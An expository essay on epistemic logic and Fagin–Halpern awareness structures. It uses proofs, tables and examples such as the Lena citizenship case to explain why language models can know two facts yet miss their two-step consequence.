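# Awareness logic and the consequences that language models fail to draw

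## Why possible-worlds logic makes knowledge closed under consequence

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It adds an operator K to propositional logic, where Kφ means "the agent knows that φ", and studies which principles hold for K. Georg Henrik von Wright began its formal study in 1951. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* gave K the interpretation that most of the field still uses, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its information. This implies that an agent that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, so anyone who knows the axioms of geometry knows every theorem. Logicians call this property, which no person or machine has, logical omniscience.

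Awareness logics are one family of solutions to this closure problem. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Later researchers have kept this idea but varied what awareness consists of. "Awareness" here is a technical term for the sentences an agent has available, and whether the agent is conscious is a separate question.

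Language models offer a test of these logics, because an experimenter can ask a model for two facts separately and then ask what follows from them. Models often answer correctly about the facts but get the consequence wrong. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" with written reasoning switched off. The models got only 37 to 64 percent of these two-step questions right, even when counting only questions for which the model had already answered each component fact correctly. In standard epistemic logic, an agent that knows the facts but not their consequence cannot exist. The proof is short, and it shows where the logic has to change to allow such an agent.

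One can apply the logic to software without a theory of machine minds. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) count robots and message buffers as agents in the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and find it useful to attribute knowledge even to wires.

### Worlds, accessibility and the operator K

A possible-worlds model, also called a Kripke model, has three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) writes as M = (W, R, V). W is a non-empty set of worlds. R is the accessibility relation: wRv means that at world w the agent considers world v possible. V fixes which atomic propositions are true at which worlds. "Not", "and" and "if … then" follow their usual truth tables inside each world, and K has this clause:

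$$M, w \models K\varphi \quad \text{iff} \quad M, v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } wRv.$$

If R is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, it divides W into groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart using its information. This division is called the agent's information partition. The general definition allows R to be any relation on W.

For an example, suppose that a language model has learned, through further training, that a woman named Lena has changed her citizenship and is now Japanese. The case comes from Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Three sentences matter:

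- **b**: Lena is a citizen of Japan.
- **h**: H is Japan's head of state.
- **a**: H is the head of state of Lena's country.

The rule "if b and h then a" connects them. Here is a model with three worlds, of which w₁ is the actual one:

| World | b | h | a | (b ∧ h) → a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ | true | true | true | true |
| w₂ | true | false | false | true |
| w₃ | false | true | false | true |

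An agent at w₁ considers all three worlds possible. It knows the rule, which is true in all of them, but it doesn't know b, h or a, because each is false in at least one. When the agent learns b, it rules out w₃, but h and a are still open because both are false at w₂. When it then learns h, it rules out w₂. Only w₁ is left, and a is true there, so the agent knows a although nobody told it a. The model has no stage at which the agent knows b and h but still has to work out a, because ruling out the worlds where b or h is false also rules out every world where a is false.

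### The closure proofs

What happened to a is an instance of a general principle, closure under known implication: whoever knows φ and knows "if φ then ψ" also knows ψ. In symbols,

$$(K\varphi \land K(\varphi \to \psi)) \to K\psi.$$

*Proof.* Let Kφ and K(φ → ψ) hold at w, and take any world v with wRv. By the clause for K, both φ and φ → ψ are true at v. The truth table for "if … then" makes ψ true at v as well. Since v was an arbitrary accessible world, ψ is true at all of them, and that is what Kψ means at w. ∎

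Lena's case has two premises, so we must first join them, using the same reasoning as before. If b is true at every accessible world and h is too, then so is "b and h". Hence Kb and Kh give K(b ∧ h), and the principle then gives Ka. The joining step represents combining two facts the agent already knows, and an agent could in principle fail to combine them rather than fail to apply the rule.

Three related results come almost for free. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model.

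| Principle | Statement | Why it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of all logical truths | If φ is valid, the agent knows φ. | φ is true at every world, so at every accessible one. |
| Closure under valid implication | If φ → ψ is valid and the agent knows φ, it knows ψ. | The agent knows φ → ψ, as a logical truth; closure under known implication does the rest. |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If φ ↔ ψ is valid, the agent knows φ exactly when it knows ψ. | Valid implication runs in both directions. |

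Authors label these principles differently. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* notes that the first is often called the problem of irrelevant knowledge. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reserves "logical omniscience" for the knowledge of necessary truths and uses "the problem of deduction" for the failure to draw what follows from one's beliefs. The awareness logic in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) is meant to avoid a list of principles that includes all three in the table. For language models, the problem of deduction is the pressing one, because nobody minds if a model does not hold every tautology, but a model that misses a two-step inference gets an ordinary question wrong.

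Closure under equivalence is perhaps the strangest of these properties. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who has long defended the possible-worlds picture of belief. William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it cannot." By closure, William knew that too, even though he lived in the seventeenth century and had no concept of a nuclear weapon. The operator K treats the two sentences alike because it depends only on the worlds where a sentence is true, and those are the same for both.

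Small language models violate this kind of principle in a more everyday way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three of them on 20 two-step chains, with the final question of each chain phrased in more than one way. Gemma-3-1B answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly. It answered 11 of the 20 composed questions correctly in one phrasing and 11 in another, but only nine in both, so its success depended on the wording for four chains. Results from 20 chains and a one-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for any general claim. But if the two phrasings mean the same thing, even one such chain is enough to show that the standard logic does not describe an agent correctly.

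### No choice of worlds avoids the result

Perhaps a more cleverly built possible-worlds model could represent an agent's failure to draw a consequence. It would need a world w at which the agent knows p and knows "if p then q" but does not know q.

If an agent knew p and "if p then q" but not q, then q would be false at some accessible world v. Both p and "if p then q" would be true at v, because whatever an agent knows is true at every accessible world. No valuation allows this, because a conditional with a true antecedent and a false consequent is false. Adding worlds does not help, because p and "if p then q" must be true at any new accessible world too. Changing the accessibility relation R does not help either, because R only determines which worlds are accessible and does not affect what is true in them.

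Other principles that philosophers dispute depend on properties of the accessibility relation R. The principle that what an agent knows is true holds in exactly those models where every world can access itself, so one can give it up by dropping that requirement. The principle that if an agent knows something, then it knows that it knows it depends in the same way on R being transitive. But closure under known implication depends on no property of R, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as part of a theorem. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* concludes that the possible-worlds approach suits only "ideal knowers".

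The same proof shows that belief is closed under consequence. In possible-worlds logic, a belief operator is a K whose accessible worlds need not include the actual one, so beliefs can be false. This matters for Lena because researchers who edit facts into language models often choose false ones, so that the model cannot have learned them before. One might hesitate to say that a model "knows" a false sentence. We can call it a belief instead, but the closure problem remains.

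A better reply is that the agent does not know the rule "if b and h then a". Standard logic can represent this if we add a fourth world to the table, in which b and h are true and a is false. An agent that considers only w₁ and this new world possible knows b and h but does not know a. This breaks no principle, because the agent does not know the rule either. The logic allows the fourth world as long as b, h and a are three unanalysed letters.

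The sentences have internal structure, though, and once first-order logic makes it visible the reply fails. Write C(x, y) for "x is a citizen of y" and S(x, y) for "x is the head of state of y". Then the inference is

$$C(\text{Lena}, \text{Japan}),\; S(H, \text{Japan}) \;\;\vdash\;\; \exists y\,\bigl(C(\text{Lena}, y) \land S(H, y)\bigr).$$

The conclusion is that there is a country of which Lena is a citizen and H is the head of state. It follows by logic alone, with Japan as the witness. The English phrase "Lena's country" also suggests that she has only one, but the formula does not depend on this. The fourth world was never a possible world, because no interpretation of the names and predicates makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The rule is a logical truth, so every agent in the standard semantics knows it, and ignorance of the rule cannot fully explain missing a.

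Experiments also indicate that the models can apply the pattern. When Detkov and colleagues put the component facts into the prompt, using invented names so that memory could not help, the same models answered every two-step question correctly. The models may still be able to apply the pattern only to text in the prompt and not to facts stored in their weights, but K cannot express this difference.

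Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* already warns against inferring that a person knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since they may fail to see the connection. Hintikka responded by reinterpreting the vocabulary. Someone who knows p and misses its consequence q is not irrational, but q is "defensible" given what they know, and its denial is "indefensible". Critics objected that this treats a limit of the agent as a fault in a proposition. The reinterpretation does show that K is useful for describing what follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent can access it. Writers on awareness keep K for this purpose and call it implicit knowledge, while explicit knowledge is what the agent can use or report.

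*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses at length a machine of Stalnaker's that illustrates the gap. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component computes whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine's behavior can't depend on whether the sum is odd or even until someone adds a third component that reads the other two. If K stands for the information the machine carries, possible-worlds logic describes the machine the same way with or without the third component.

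The introductory chapter of *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) mentions in parentheses the assumption that all agents can reason perfectly. The proofs above show that this assumption follows from the clause for K. To remove it, one must either let the agent consider worlds where logic fails or require more for knowledge than truth in all accessible worlds, as Fagin and Halpern do with awareness sets.

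### Omission and contradiction

So far, "the agent does not know a" has covered two different failures. In an omission, the model gives neither the conclusion nor anything incompatible with it. In a contradiction, the model gives an answer that is incompatible with the conclusion.

Shi describes both a contradiction and an omission in the Lena case. After the edit, the model correctly says that she is a citizen of Japan. Asked for the head of state of her country, it sometimes names the head of state of her old country, which is a contradiction if a country has only one head of state at a time. At other times it answers "Japan". It is more sensible to treat this answer as an omission, because the model has reached the entity that links the two facts, called the bridge, but has not gone on to name a person. Such answers made up 25 to 56 percent of the errors on questions where the new fact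 had to serve as the bridge, for two editing methods, plain fine-tuning and CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another model. They also occur without editing. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* typically went wrong by naming the bridge, for instance "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

The two failures support different conclusions about what the model knows. Answering "Japan" is decent evidence that the model knows b. Naming the old head of state is evidence that it doesn't, because someone who had never heard of Lena's change of citizenship would give the same answer. A researcher who counts both answers only as wrong will mix failures to combine two known facts with failures to know one of them in the context of the question.

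Standard logic also treats the two failures unequally. An omission is Kb and Kh without Ka, which the proof above rules out. A contradiction is Kb and Kh together with K¬a. If K means knowledge, this is impossible too, because whatever is known is true, and b, h and ¬a cannot all be true. If K means belief, every accessible world must make b, h and ¬a true. No world does, so a contradiction is possible only if the agent considers no world possible. Halpern and Pucella allow such structures in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* and note that "K(false)" is true in them. Every sentence is then true in all accessible worlds, because there are none, so the agent believes everything. A model that gives the wrong head of state for one woman's country would also have to believe, for example, that Paris is in Peru.

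Even logics designed for limited reasoners can fail to distinguish omissions from contradictions. In one approach that Halpern and Pucella review, an agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each sentence, and the agent knows the sentence if the answer is "Yes". For the sentence a, "?" is an omission and "No" is a contradiction. But the same formula, that the agent does not know a, is true in both cases, and *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* states that its logic cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a second question, about ¬a.

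A model can also contradict itself across two conversations. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write formal proofs and, in a separate task, judge whether single inferences were valid. Models often used a faulty inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when judging it alone. Each answer can be consistent with the rest of its own conversation, so a test that checks one prompt at a time can miss the contradiction.

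## Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets

Fagin and Halpern started from the logic in Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), which separates explicit belief, what an agent actively holds true, from implicit belief, what follows from it. Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", which can leave a sentence without a truth value or make it both true and false. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so in a situation where p is both true and false, the conditional is true even if q is not. An agent who considers such a situation can therefore believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. But the logic also lets an agent believe "p and not p", which is a strong assumption to make just to describe someone who has overlooked something.

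Fagin and Halpern presented three logics of their own at an artificial intelligence conference in 1985. The full paper came out in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987, though later authors often date it to 1988. One of the three extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs, and made it impossible to believe a contradiction. This brought closure under known implication back. An agent in this logic could still be unaware of some atomic propositions, but that was not enough to model a reasoner with limited resources. Fagin and Halpern therefore needed a way for an agent to miss q without believing anything contradictory about p. Their logic of general awareness provides one, by giving the agent an arbitrary set of sentences. (The remaining logic, which divides an agent into a "society of minds", is a rival to awareness sets.)

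### The definition

An awareness structure is a possible-worlds model with one more component: M = (W, R, V, 𝒜). The worlds W, the accessibility relation R and the valuation V are as before. The function 𝒜 assigns a set of sentences to each world w, and 𝒜(w) is the agent's awareness set at w. With several agents, each has its own R and its own 𝒜. The language has three operators, I for implicit knowledge, A for awareness and E for explicit knowledge:

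$$
\begin{aligned}
M, w \models I\varphi \quad &\text{iff} \quad M, v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } wRv,\\
M, w \models A\varphi \quad &\text{iff} \quad \varphi \in \mathcal{A}(w),\\
M, w \models E\varphi \quad &\text{iff} \quad M, w \models I\varphi \text{ and } M, w \models A\varphi.
\end{aligned}
$$

The implicit knowledge operator I is the standard operator K renamed, so it is still closed under consequence. (Many papers keep K for implicit knowledge and write X for explicit knowledge.) The agent explicitly knows exactly the sentences that are true in all accessible worlds and belong to 𝒜(w).

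Fagin and colleagues put no restriction on the awareness set. It may contain both a sentence and its negation, only one of them, or neither. It may contain "p or q" but not "q or p". An agent can be aware of a sentence without believing it, and can even be aware of a sentence that it knows to be false.

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) gives an example with an investor and a fund broker in a model with a single world. In that world, the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow, and Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. Each person considers only this world possible, so each implicitly knows both facts. The sentence about Amazon is in the broker's awareness set but not in the investor's, so only the broker explicitly knows it. Standard epistemic logic could not distinguish the two people, because R is the same for both.

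### A countermodel with one world

Closure under known implication can also fail in a model with only one world. Suppose the only world, w, is accessible from itself, p and q are true there, and the awareness set contains p and "if p then q" but not q.

| Sentence | True at w | I | A | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p → q | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q | yes | yes | no | no |

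The agent explicitly knows p and "if p then q" but does not explicitly know q, a combination that no possible-worlds model allows for K. The old proof still shows that q is true in every accessible world, but that now gives only Iq. The agent has ruled out every world but the actual one, so its ignorance of q can't come from a lack of information.

The same structure describes the case of Lena, the woman who became a citizen of Japan. Suppose that a language model considers only the actual world possible and that its awareness set contains b (she is a citizen of Japan), h (H is Japan's head of state) and the rule "if b and h then a", where a is "H is the head of state of Lena's country". If the set does not contain a, the model explicitly knows b, h and the rule but not a. A later awareness set might include a, but the structure does not represent the reasoning needed to add it.

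Other closure principles fail just as easily. The rows below all use the same single world, where p and q are true, and differ only in the awareness set.

| Principle | Awareness set | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of all logical truths | {p} | The agent does not explicitly know p ∨ ¬p. |
| Closure under valid implication | {p} | It explicitly knows p but not p ∨ q. |
| Closure under logical equivalence | {p ∨ q} | It explicitly knows p ∨ q but not q ∨ p. |
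| Joining two known facts | {p, q} | It explicitly knows p and q but not p ∧ q. |
| Splitting a known conjunction | {p ∧ q} | It explicitly knows p ∧ q but neither p nor q. |

Because awareness sets can separate equivalent sentences, William III's can include the sentence about avoiding war with France and leave out the equivalent one about nuclear war. Even swapping the two halves of "p or q" can matter. Fagin and colleagues defend this with the example of a program that works on the left half first. If p is easy to establish and q is not, the program answers "p or q" quickly and gets stuck on "q or p". They also invite the reader to multiply the numbers from 1 to 9 in order and then multiply by 0, a calculation that is easier with the 0 first. In the handbook chapter *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) suggests using order-dependent awareness to model search results, since people stop reading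 a list when they find something satisfactory, and so the order affects which results they are aware of. Schipper adds that nobody had yet developed such a model.

An agent can also fail to know what it knows, even when R is an equivalence relation. Take two worlds, w and v, that the agent cannot tell apart, with p true at both. At w the awareness set contains p and "I explicitly know p", and at v it is empty. The agent therefore explicitly knows p at w but not at v. Because it cannot tell the two worlds apart, at w it does not know that it explicitly knows p, although it is aware of the sentence "I explicitly know p". Fagin and colleagues note that this failure disappears if the agent has the same awareness set at all worlds it cannot tell apart.

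### The closure principle that survives

One closure principle for explicit knowledge is left, and it holds in every awareness structure:

$$(E\varphi \land E(\varphi \to \psi) \land A\psi) \to E\psi.$$

*Proof.* Let the left-hand side be true at w. Explicit knowledge implies implicit knowledge, so Iφ and I(φ → ψ) are true at w. Implicit knowledge is closed under known implication, so Iψ is true as well. Together with Aψ, this is Eψ. ∎

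The other principles in the table also hold once the agent is aware of the conclusion. For example, an agent explicitly knows every logical truth it is aware of. So the logic can represent an agent's failure to draw a consequence of what it explicitly knows only by leaving that consequence out of the agent's awareness set.

The proof never uses the agent's awareness of the premises, so it establishes a stronger result. If the agent implicitly knows φ and "if φ then ψ", then awareness of ψ alone is enough for explicit knowledge of ψ. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* objects to this result with the example of a geometry exam. Two students must say whether a certain angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Proving that it is takes several steps and three facts, one of which is that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles.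 Both students implicitly know all three facts and the rules for each step. One student is aware of everything in the geometry proof. The other has not thought of the exterior-angle fact or the intermediate result it leads to, so she gets stuck. Yet she is aware of the conclusion, and it follows from what she implicitly knows, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees.

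I think this objection is right about the student, and it matters for Lena's case too.

An awareness set can leave out "b and h" to record that the model has never put the two facts together. But the omission has no effect on whether the model explicitly knows a. Implicit knowledge covers everything that follows from b and h together, including a, so the model explicitly knows a if it is aware of a. The logic can describe an agent that fails at an intermediate step, but it cannot represent that failure as the reason the agent misses the conclusion.

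The wording of a question can therefore affect what an agent is aware of. "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?" does not mention H, so an agent can read it and remain unaware of a. "Is H the head of state of Lena's country?" contains a. If reading a sentence is enough to become aware of it, an agent that explicitly knows b, h and the rule must also know a once someone asks the yes/no question. Omissions should then occur only on open questions, and a multiple-choice question that lists H among the options should also prevent them.

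How plausible this is depends on what the agent has to do to answer the question. In one example from the geometry paper, a woman reading a cookbook isn't thinking about the colour of her phone, but she can report it as soon as someone asks, because she has nothing to work out. The paper sets aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate, because the difficulty there is the size of the search. That player may well go on missing the checkmate after someone asks whether there is one. Fagin and Halpern's definition treats the two cases alike, provided that the player is aware of the sentence "there is a checkmate".

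### Why awareness only subtracts

Awareness sets can remove sentences from what an agent knows, but they never add any. This limits the errors that the logic can describe.

*Claim.* If at least one world is accessible from w, then all the sentences that the agent explicitly believes at w can be true together.

*Proof.* Let v be a world accessible from w, and let Eφ be true at w. Then Iφ is true at w, so φ is true at every accessible world, including v. The same v works for every sentence that the agent explicitly believes, so all of them are true at v. ∎

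An agent can therefore explicitly believe b and h without explicitly believing a, but an agent with an accessible world cannot explicitly believe b, h and "not a", since no possible world makes all three true. When a language model answers "Japan" to the question about Lena's head of state, one can describe it as knowing b and h and being unaware of a. That description does not fit a model that names the head of state of her old country. One could say instead that this model does not know b in this conversation, because it considers a world possible where Lena never changed her citizenship. That may be correct, but it explains the answer through R alone, without using awareness.

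The proof also shows that every false explicit belief is already a false implicit belief, which the agent has because R leaves out the actual world. Enlarging the awareness set while R stays the same can make such a belief explicit but cannot create one. It also cannot remove a correct belief, at least for sentences that are not themselves about awareness or explicit knowledge. If extra text in a prompt makes a model abandon a correct answer, the text must have changed more than the model's awareness.

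The claim requires an accessible world. Fagin and colleagues point out that without one, the agent implicitly believes everything, as in standard logic, while its explicit beliefs are exactly the sentences in its awareness set. The agent could then explicitly believe b, h and "not a" without explicitly believing that Paris is in Peru. But the awareness set is now just a list of the agent's explicit beliefs, and the possible worlds contribute nothing. This option is unavailable for knowledge, which requires the actual world to be accessible from itself.

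### What awareness could mean

Fagin and colleagues leave the cognitive meaning of awareness open. They suggest that "the agent is aware of φ" might mean that the agent is familiar with all the propositions in φ, that it can figure out whether φ is true, or that it can compute the truth of φ within some time T. They consider this flexibility the strength of the approach, but the different readings lead to different conclusions about Lena.

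If awareness means familiarity, explicit knowledge is again closed under implication. Anyone familiar with everything in "if p then q" is familiar with everything in q, so an agent that explicitly knows p and "if p then q" is aware of q and, by the surviving principle, explicitly knows q. Fagin and colleagues show that closure holds whenever the awareness set contains all the parts of each sentence in it, an assumption they say looks innocuous. This assumption rules out the one-world countermodel, whose awareness set contains "if p then q" but not q. Vocabulary-based awareness, the version most common in economics, satisfies the assumption.

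The time-limited reading avoids the result. A program can recognise "p or not p" as a tautology without working out whether p is true, so it can be aware of the whole sentence but not of its parts. For a language model, T could be the computation it performs before it starts to answer. A model that states b and h separately but cannot work out a within that limit is then unaware of a, and its failure to infer a is consistent with the logic.

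But on this reading the surviving principle is little more than a truism, that an agent knows the conclusion if it knows the premises and can compute in time whether the conclusion is true. The logic also no longer makes the prediction about yes/no questions, because mentioning H in the question does not guarantee that the model can finish the computation. Anyone who uses awareness to explain Lena's case has to choose between a reading on which the logic makes a risky prediction and one on which it mostly restates what happened. An independent measurement of what the model can compute within T would make the second reading more informative.

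### What implicit knowledge could mean

Schipper, an economist, objects to the other half of the definition, finding implicit knowledge very hard to interpret when the agent is unaware of what it supposedly knows. It is as if Isaac Newton said that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Economists care about knowledge that can guide a person's decisions and that experiments on choices could in principle reveal, and knowledge outside awareness seems to meet neither condition.

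A common reply is that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if it became aware of the sentence. Schipper objects that becoming aware of something may change the agent's state of mind, so what it then knows might differ from what it implicitly knew before. Halpern has dropped the operator I from the language and stated the axioms using only explicit knowledge and awareness, but this only hides the problem, because the relation R is still in the model and still represents implicit knowledge.

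Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, present the dispute as a fictional dinner conversation between an economist, a computer scientist and other guests. The computer scientist proposes to test for implicit knowledge by making the system aware of a proposition and seeing whether it knows it. The economist answers that this tests only explicit knowledge, since the procedure destroys what it was meant to detect. The computer scientist also argues that the designer of a distributed system may have a good idea of what information the system carries, and needs a way to describe it whether or not the system can use it. This is a decent defence for software that someone designed piece by piece, but it is weaker for a language model, which acquires most of its facts in training. Still, a researcher who has just edited in Lena's citizenship does know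 what the edit was supposed to add.

Schipper directs the objection at agents who lack the concepts altogether, as Newton did. He concedes that it may be misguided for other notions of awareness, because an agent that falls short of omniscience in some other way may have implicit knowledge that is "to a certain extent present in the mind".

Lena's case is of this milder kind. If the model can state b and h and can apply the rule, then saying that it implicitly knows a just means that a follows from things it explicitly knows. Belardinelli and Schipper mention two approaches that define implicit knowledge as what an agent could deduce from its explicit knowledge, in one case with background information, and they find both easy to interpret. Fagin and Halpern's operator I covers more. In the one-world model, if the awareness set contains only p, the agent still implicitly knows q, though q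 does not follow from anything it explicitly knows. Newton's situation is of this kind. An experimenter can avoid relying on this broader kind of implicit knowledge by first checking that the model can state the component facts.

The economist's complaint about testing is also less serious for a language model than for a person. An experimenter can ask an open question in one conversation and the yes/no version in another, starting from the same weights each time, so the yes/no question cannot affect the answer to the open one. The two conversations come close to what the computer scientist at the dinner wants, two states with the same implicit knowledge and different awareness. Schipper's worry about the changed state of mind still applies, because naming H in a prompt may do more to the model than make it aware of a sentence.

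## Awareness limited by vocabulary

When economists call someone unaware of something, they usually mean that the person lacks the concept, as Newton lacked the concept of relativity. They also assume that the person reasons perfectly about everything else. Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets are too permissive for this purpose because they can also describe someone who knows "p or q" but not "q or p", so economists add two restrictions.

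Write At(φ) for the set of atomic propositions that occur in φ, so that At("if p then not q") is {p, q}. Awareness is vocabulary-based if, at every world w,

$$\varphi \in \mathcal{A}(w) \quad \text{iff} \quad \mathrm{At}(\varphi) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(w).$$

The other restriction is that agents know what they are aware of: if wRv, then 𝒜(w) = 𝒜(v). In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo call awareness "propositionally determined" when it satisfies both restrictions.

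The restrictions mainly serve to isolate one cause of bad decisions. Suppose someone signs a contract that doesn't cover a possible event. If the model allows for both logical mistakes and missing concepts, an economist can't tell which explains the contract. The restrictions also fit what it means to have a concept. Schipper points out that anyone who can think that a mould has antibiotic properties can also think that it doesn't, so awareness of a sentence and of its negation should go together. Agents should also know what they are aware of, because an agent whose awareness differed between two worlds could tell them apart by noticing what it was able to think about.

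The vocabulary condition is still strong. Schipper asks whether someone who can think about each atomic proposition can also think about all of them joined in a complicated sentence, since people sometimes fail to "connect various thoughts". Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, objects to how the condition treats sentences about other people. The atoms of "Ann knows that p" are just the atoms of p, so anyone aware of p counts as aware of this sentence, even if they have never heard of Ann and have no concept of knowledge.

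### Closure returns

Vocabulary-based awareness makes explicit knowledge closed under known implication again:

$$(E\varphi \land E(\varphi \to \psi)) \to E\psi.$$

*Proof.* Let Eφ and E(φ → ψ) hold at w. Explicit knowledge requires awareness, so φ → ψ is in 𝒜(w), and so are all its atoms. These include every atom of ψ, so ψ is in 𝒜(w) too, which means that Aψ holds. In every awareness structure, an agent that explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ and is aware of ψ explicitly knows ψ. ∎

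The vocabulary condition also restores the rule that an agent explicitly knows the conjunction of any two facts it explicitly knows. An agent that explicitly knows both φ and ψ is aware of all their atoms, and is therefore aware of "φ and ψ".

Together these results rule out the omission in Lena's case. An agent that explicitly knows b (Lena is a citizen of Japan), h (H is Japan's head of state) and the rule "if b and h then a" must explicitly know a (H is the head of state of Lena's country). The agent could be unaware of a, and therefore of the rule, only if a is treated as an unanalysed letter. If vocabulary instead consists of names and relations, a contains nothing unfamiliar, because Lena, H, citizenship and being head of state all occur in b and h.

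### The axioms

Halpern gave an axiom system for this logic in 2001. The version that Schipper presents is sound and complete for awareness structures that satisfy both restrictions and in which R is an equivalence relation. Sound means that every provable sentence is true at all worlds of all such structures, and complete means that every sentence true at all of them is provable. Besides propositional tautologies and modus ponens, the system contains the following:

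| Axiom or rule | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge implies awareness | Eφ → Aφ |
| Symmetry | A¬φ ↔ Aφ |
| Awareness of conjunctions | A(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (Aφ ∧ Aψ) |
| Awareness of attitudes | Aφ ↔ AEφ and Aφ ↔ AAφ |
| Awareness introspection | Aφ → EAφ |
| Axiom K | (Eφ ∧ E(φ → ψ)) → Eψ |
| Truth | Eφ → φ |
| Positive introspection | Eφ → EEφ |
| Weak negative introspection | (¬Eφ ∧ Aφ) → E¬Eφ |
| Knowledge of theorems | If φ is provable, so is Aφ → Eφ |

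Axiom K is the closure principle from standard epistemic logic, with explicit knowledge in place of K. Halpern's original axiom also required Aψ, as Halpern and Rêgo report, but the other axioms make this condition redundant. An agent that explicitly knows "if φ then ψ" is aware of that sentence, which abbreviates "not (φ and not ψ)". The agent is therefore aware of "φ and not ψ" by symmetry. It is then aware of "not ψ" by the conjunction axiom, and of ψ by symmetry again.

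The operator A is also redundant in these structures, because one can define awareness through knowledge:

$$A\varphi \leftrightarrow (E\varphi \lor E\neg E\varphi).$$

*Proof.* From right to left, explicit knowledge requires awareness, and ¬Eφ has the same atoms as φ. From left to right, suppose that the agent is aware of φ but does not explicitly know it. Then it does not implicitly know φ either. Since R is an equivalence relation, the same is true at every accessible world, so the agent implicitly knows ¬Eφ. It has the vocabulary of ¬Eφ, so it knows this explicitly. ∎

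The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had used this equivalence as their definition of awareness in 1994. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, gives a counterexample. An investor believes that he knows a firm to be profitable, but the firm is committing fraud and losing money. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The definition therefore makes him unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has a belief about it. The equivalence holds in Halpern's structures only because an agent there never mistakes a false belief for knowledge. Researchers often edit false facts into language models, so a logic for these models needs to treat awareness as a separate notion.

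### What the restricted logic still blocks

An agent in this logic explicitly knows every consequence of its explicit knowledge that it can state in its own vocabulary, so it misses only consequences that contain an unfamiliar term.

Someone with a limited vocabulary can fail to know a logical truth explicitly. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) mention a doctor 50 years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. Let f be "the patient has a fever" and d "the patient has AIDS", and suppose f is the only atomic proposition the doctor is aware of. "f or not f" is true in all worlds and uses only f, so the doctor explicitly knows it. "d or not d" is also true in all worlds, so the doctor implicitly knows it. But the doctor doesn't explicitly know it, because it contains d and so falls outside the awareness set. Dekel and colleagues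 find it hard to say what knowing such a sentence would mean for someone who has never thought of d.

The other inference that fails is from p to "p or q". Elliott imagines a man named Iggy who has no concept of a kangaroo. Let p be "Sydney is on the southeast coast of Australia" and q be "there are kangaroos as far north as the Cape York Peninsula". Iggy has learned p, which leaves two possible worlds, and his vocabulary contains only p.

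| Sentence | World with kangaroos there | World without them | I | A | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | true | true | yes | yes | yes |
| q | true | false | no | no | no |
| p ∨ q | true | true | yes | no | no |

Iggy explicitly knows p but not "p or q", although "p or q" follows from p. Elliott stresses that unlimited memory and time would not help Iggy, because he cannot reason his way from the concepts he has to the one he lacks.

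This difference from Fagin and Halpern's general logic shows up in all the closure principles:

| Principle | When it can fail with vocabulary-based awareness |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge of all logical truths | The truth contains an unfamiliar atom. |
| Closure under valid implication | The conclusion contains an unfamiliar atom. |
| Closure under logical equivalence | The equivalent sentence contains an unfamiliar atom. |
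| Joining two known facts | Never |
| Splitting a known conjunction | Never |
| Closure under known implication | Never |

William III can therefore still fail to know the equivalent sentence about nuclear war. But if he knows "p or q", he must also know "q or p", and if he knows the axioms of geometry, he must also know every theorem stated in the same terms.

### The impossibility theorem

Economists usually model knowledge with events, which are sets of worlds, rather than with sentences. For example, the event that it rains is the set of worlds where it rains. Let W be the set of all worlds, and let ¬F be the set of worlds outside the event F. Let K(F) be the set of worlds where the agent knows F, and U(F) the set where the agent is unaware of F. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model can contain any unawareness.

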